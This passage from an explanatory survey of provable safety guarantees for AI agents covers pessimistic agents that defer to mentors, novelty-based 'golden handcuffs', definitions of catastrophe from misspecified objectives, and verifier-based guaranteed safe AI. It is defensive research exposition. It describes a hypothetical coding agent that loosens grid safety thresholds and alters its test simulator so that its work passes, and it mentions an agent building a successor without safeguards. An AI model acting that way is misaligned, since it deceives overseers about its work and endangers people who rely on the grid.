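All of this assumes that somebody has chosen the features. Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) proves a guarantee that doesn't need a list of features. The agent considers complete world models, which are programs that predict its next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far. It selects models in order of posterior probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds $\beta$. (This $\beta$ isn't a penalty strength.) If four models have probabilities of 60, 25, 12 and 3 percent and $\beta$ is 0.95, the agent keeps the first three. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.

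The agent can also let a mentor, such as a human operator, choose an action for it. The main theorem covers any event $E$ that a program can recognize from the agent's history and next action within a set limit on computation. With high probability, the agent never causes $E$ unless $E$ has happened before, so if $E$ ever happens, the mentor chose the action the first time.

The proof uses a second world model that makes the same predictions as the true model until $E$ happens, and predicts zero reward forever after that. While $E$ has never happened, every observation fits both models equally well, so experience can't make the second model less probable relative to the true one. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the agent therefore keeps the second model, and any policy that would cause $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent picks a policy with a positive worst-case value if there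 is one, and otherwise defers to the mentor.

The probability that this works for the agent's whole lifetime is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)},$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the twin's prior probability. (The paper writes this as a product of two factors.) If the twin's prior is one in a million, a 99 percent guarantee needs $\beta$ to be at least 0.99999999.

The agent starts with every world model that fits the computing budget, including a twin for each event that a program can recognize with little enough computation, so nobody has to write the twin or think of $E$. Alice's robot would have a model in which reward ends once it drives onto a red cell, although she never thought of lava. This also solves the problem with colour-coded terrain, because the world models don't have to be weighted sums of the colours. But $E$ must be computable from the agent's history. If no sensor responds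 to lava and nothing else in the history reveals where it is, no twin can have reward end specifically when the robot reaches lava.

The theorem covers both good and bad events. Almost any moment is new under some description. At step 5,000, for example, the agent has never been at step 5,000 before. If the agent keeps a model in which reward ends at that step whatever it does, every policy has a worst-case value of zero and the mentor has to act. Once rewards continue past that step, the agent can rule that model out. This is why Cohen and Hutter require the true rewards to stay above some small positive number.

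The agent also defers when the mentor might do much better. It estimates this by drawing one world model and one mentor model at random from its beliefs and calculating how much reward the mentor would get. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the chance of deferring goes to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

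These results assume that the true world and the mentor's policy are both among the models the agent considers. They also set no limit on how long the agent may take to reach the mentor's level. The calculation is intractable for any rich set of world models, so engineers could build only approximations, which the theorem doesn't cover. The safety result also depends on the mentor, because any event the mentor has caused is a precedent the agent can follow.

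### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proves a similar guarantee for an agent that maximizes its average reward. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is large. An agent that is used to high rewards can then gain little from a novel scheme but could lose a great deal. This generalizes the approach of giving unfamiliar terrain a pessimistic prior.

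If the agent thinks there is a probability $p$ that its reward will be $-L$ from now on, the value it expects is at most

$$1-(L+1)\,p.$$

Whenever this value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. With $L = 999$, this happens once $p$ reaches 0.2 percent.

Ebtekar and Cohen treat a moment as more novel the shorter the program needed to read the history and stop at exactly that moment. "Stop at the first red cell" is a short program, so the first encounter with lava is very novel. An ordinary moment on a dirt path usually has no such short program. The agent's prior covers all computable environments and favours those with short programs. For each short stopping program, the prior includes an environment that behaves normally until the program stops and then gives $-L$ forever. These environments play the same role as the twins, and again nobody has to list the harms.

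Let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes $E$. The agent never causes $E$ before a mentor does if

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C},$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the event. Each extra bit in the description of a harm doubles the $L$ needed to protect against it, so complicated harms need an enormous $L$. A larger $L$ also makes the agent wait for more than one precedent. If $L$ is 1,000 times the minimum, the bound implies that mentors must cause the first 36 occurrences of $E$.

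Ebtekar and Cohen also prove how quickly the agent catches up with the best of several mentors. Over $T$ steps, the number of times it falls noticeably short grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$. Under the schedule in the proof, with a discount factor of 0.99, a mentor is in charge about 70 percent of the time around step one million and 26 percent around step one billion, so a practical agent would need a different schedule.

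The safety bound improves on the earlier one because it doesn't depend on how complicated the environment is. But nobody can run this agent either, since its prior covers every computable environment. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that neural networks might approximate it. They also acknowledge that the agent can't achieve a novel result that none of its mentors could, and that it might build a successor without the same safeguards.

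Both guarantees compare the agent with a mentor, while the simple guarantee compares it with doing nothing. A mentor that did nothing would be harmless in most situations, but it would give the agent no precedent for acting. An agent that must do useful work therefore needs a mentor who is competent and safe, even in situations that somebody else created.

### When a wrong objective leads to catastrophe

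When an agent's set holds 95 percent of the probability, the strength of the guarantee depends on whose probability is used. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund and colleagues use the designer's probability. They argue against judging an agent by its own prior, because the prior is part of what the designer built. Otherwise, a wrongly confident agent would get a good safety rating because of its mistake.

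Their definition of catastrophe uses two reference values. The baseline value $V^{\varnothing}$ is what people can expect if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$ is what they can expect from a simple course of events unrelated to their preferences, such as a world whose contents are shuffled at random at every step. Performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic if

$$V \le V^{\varnothing} - \eta\,\big(V^{\varnothing}-V^{\perp}\big),$$

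so $\eta$ measures how much of the difference between the two the agent destroys. In their grid world, a person moves towards a good state and the orthogonal value is 0. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the state the person has already reached and 3.7 from later improvements.

An agent that is never worse than the baseline can't be catastrophic at any positive $\eta$. If the set has a 5 percent chance of being wrong under the designer's probabilities, the guarantee still limits the expected damage in this grid world. Total reward there lies between −10 and 10, so a failure loses at most 20, and a 5 percent chance of failure lowers the expected reward by at most 1. Performance is then at least 6.8, which is at most 13 percent of the way to the orthogonal value. Outside a toy world, the largest possible loss may be too great for this calculation to be reassuring.

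The baseline also includes what people would have done without the robot. A robot that stands still in a doorway may leave things worse than if nobody had deployed it, so "doing nothing" has to mean staying out of people's way.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues ask when a wrong objective leads to catastrophe. They consider an agent that knows its environment well and maximizes a fixed reward for outcomes. For example, a coding agent that runs an electricity grid is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and changes the simulator so the tests still pass. These changes risk a severe blackout. An agent acting at random would probably not get its code accepted.

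Their theorem gives the least information about the true objective that the stated one must contain for performance to reach a safe level $V^{\dagger}$:

$$\text{information} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; D\big(V^{\dagger}\,\big\|\,\varepsilon\big).$$

Here $p_{\text{att}}$ is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome. $\varepsilon$ is roughly how well the agent would do by pursuing an unrelated objective. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a success rate of $V^{\dagger}$ is from a rate of $\varepsilon$.

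In a simple case, outcomes are either safe or unsafe, $V^{\dagger}$ is one half, one outcome in 1,000 is safe, and each outcome has a one in a million chance of being attainable. $D$ is then about 4 bits and the minimum is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which a developer could supply. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure because they assume that a single outcome of a coding agent's work might take terabytes to describe and that the agent would need millions or billions of fallbacks. The theorem shows how the requirement grows, but whether a developer could meet it depends on these estimates.

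Better inference alone doesn't exempt a cautious agent from the theorem. Nothing it computes from the stated objective contains more information about the true objective than the stated objective does. If the agent scores each outcome by its lowest reward under any candidate objective and maximizes that score, it is still maximizing a fixed reward for outcomes, so the theorem applies.

The theorem doesn't rule out a safe pessimistic agent that compares its plans with doing nothing. What happens by default depends on the environment, so an agent that measures gains against that default isn't maximizing a reward fixed in advance. With no information about the true objective, such an agent would find every action risky and do nothing. Marklund and colleagues note that a coding agent that does nothing leaves the grid as safe as it was. The pessimistic agent's usefulness still depends on how much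 it knows about what people want.

A limited agent can also provably be useful with little information. Suppose some of the policies that look equally good in advance are in fact better than others. Then for any positive amount of information, some stated objective within that limit improves on those policies, provided the agent pursues it weakly enough to stay close to them. The proof doesn't show how to find that objective or how weakly to pursue it.

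### What a verifier could check

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that developers of high-stakes systems supply a quantitative safety guarantee. This would have three parts: a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification according to the model. The proposal allows sets of specifications and sets of world models, so "no worse than doing nothing under every candidate" could serve as a specification. A system can also satisfy that specification completely, as the paper requires, which removes the incentive to keep pushing for more.

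For linear rewards, a verifier could easily check a plan without relying on samples if the designer gave a lowest and a highest plausible weight for each feature. With 50 features, this range has $2^{50}$ corners, about a thousand trillion, but the verifier can find the worst case one feature at a time, using the lowest weight if the plan increases the feature and the highest if it decreases it. The resulting proof takes 50 multiplications and covers every objective in the range. If the true objective contains interactions between features, the verifier needs a harder calculation.

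People are difficult to predict, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model could list the ways a person might behave and the verifier could check the plan against each one. In Alice's house, the plan would have to be acceptable whether or not she enters the room. They also suggest monitors that check the model's assumptions while the system runs and switch to a simpler backup if an assumption fails. For a pessimistic agent, the backup could be the default used in its guarantee.

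The world model can still be wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple correction for this. If the chance of an error is at most $\epsilon$ per step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for $n$ steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. The proof does not establish $\epsilon$, so its value has to come from another source. With an error rate of one in 1,000, this bound is about 90 percent for 100 steps and 37 percent for 1,000.

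The verifier would also have to trust the candidate set. It could check that the agent had correctly computed its posterior from the stated objective and a model of how designers make mistakes, but not that real designers make mistakes in that way. The designers in the hunger-and-thirst game made systematic errors that a random-error model would miss. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that most kinds of data can't identify a person's reward function, even in unlimited amounts. A pessimistic agent can tolerate this ambiguity because it keeps every objective that fits the data. But the set must still contain the true objective, and a verifier can't check that it does, because nobody has written the true objective down.
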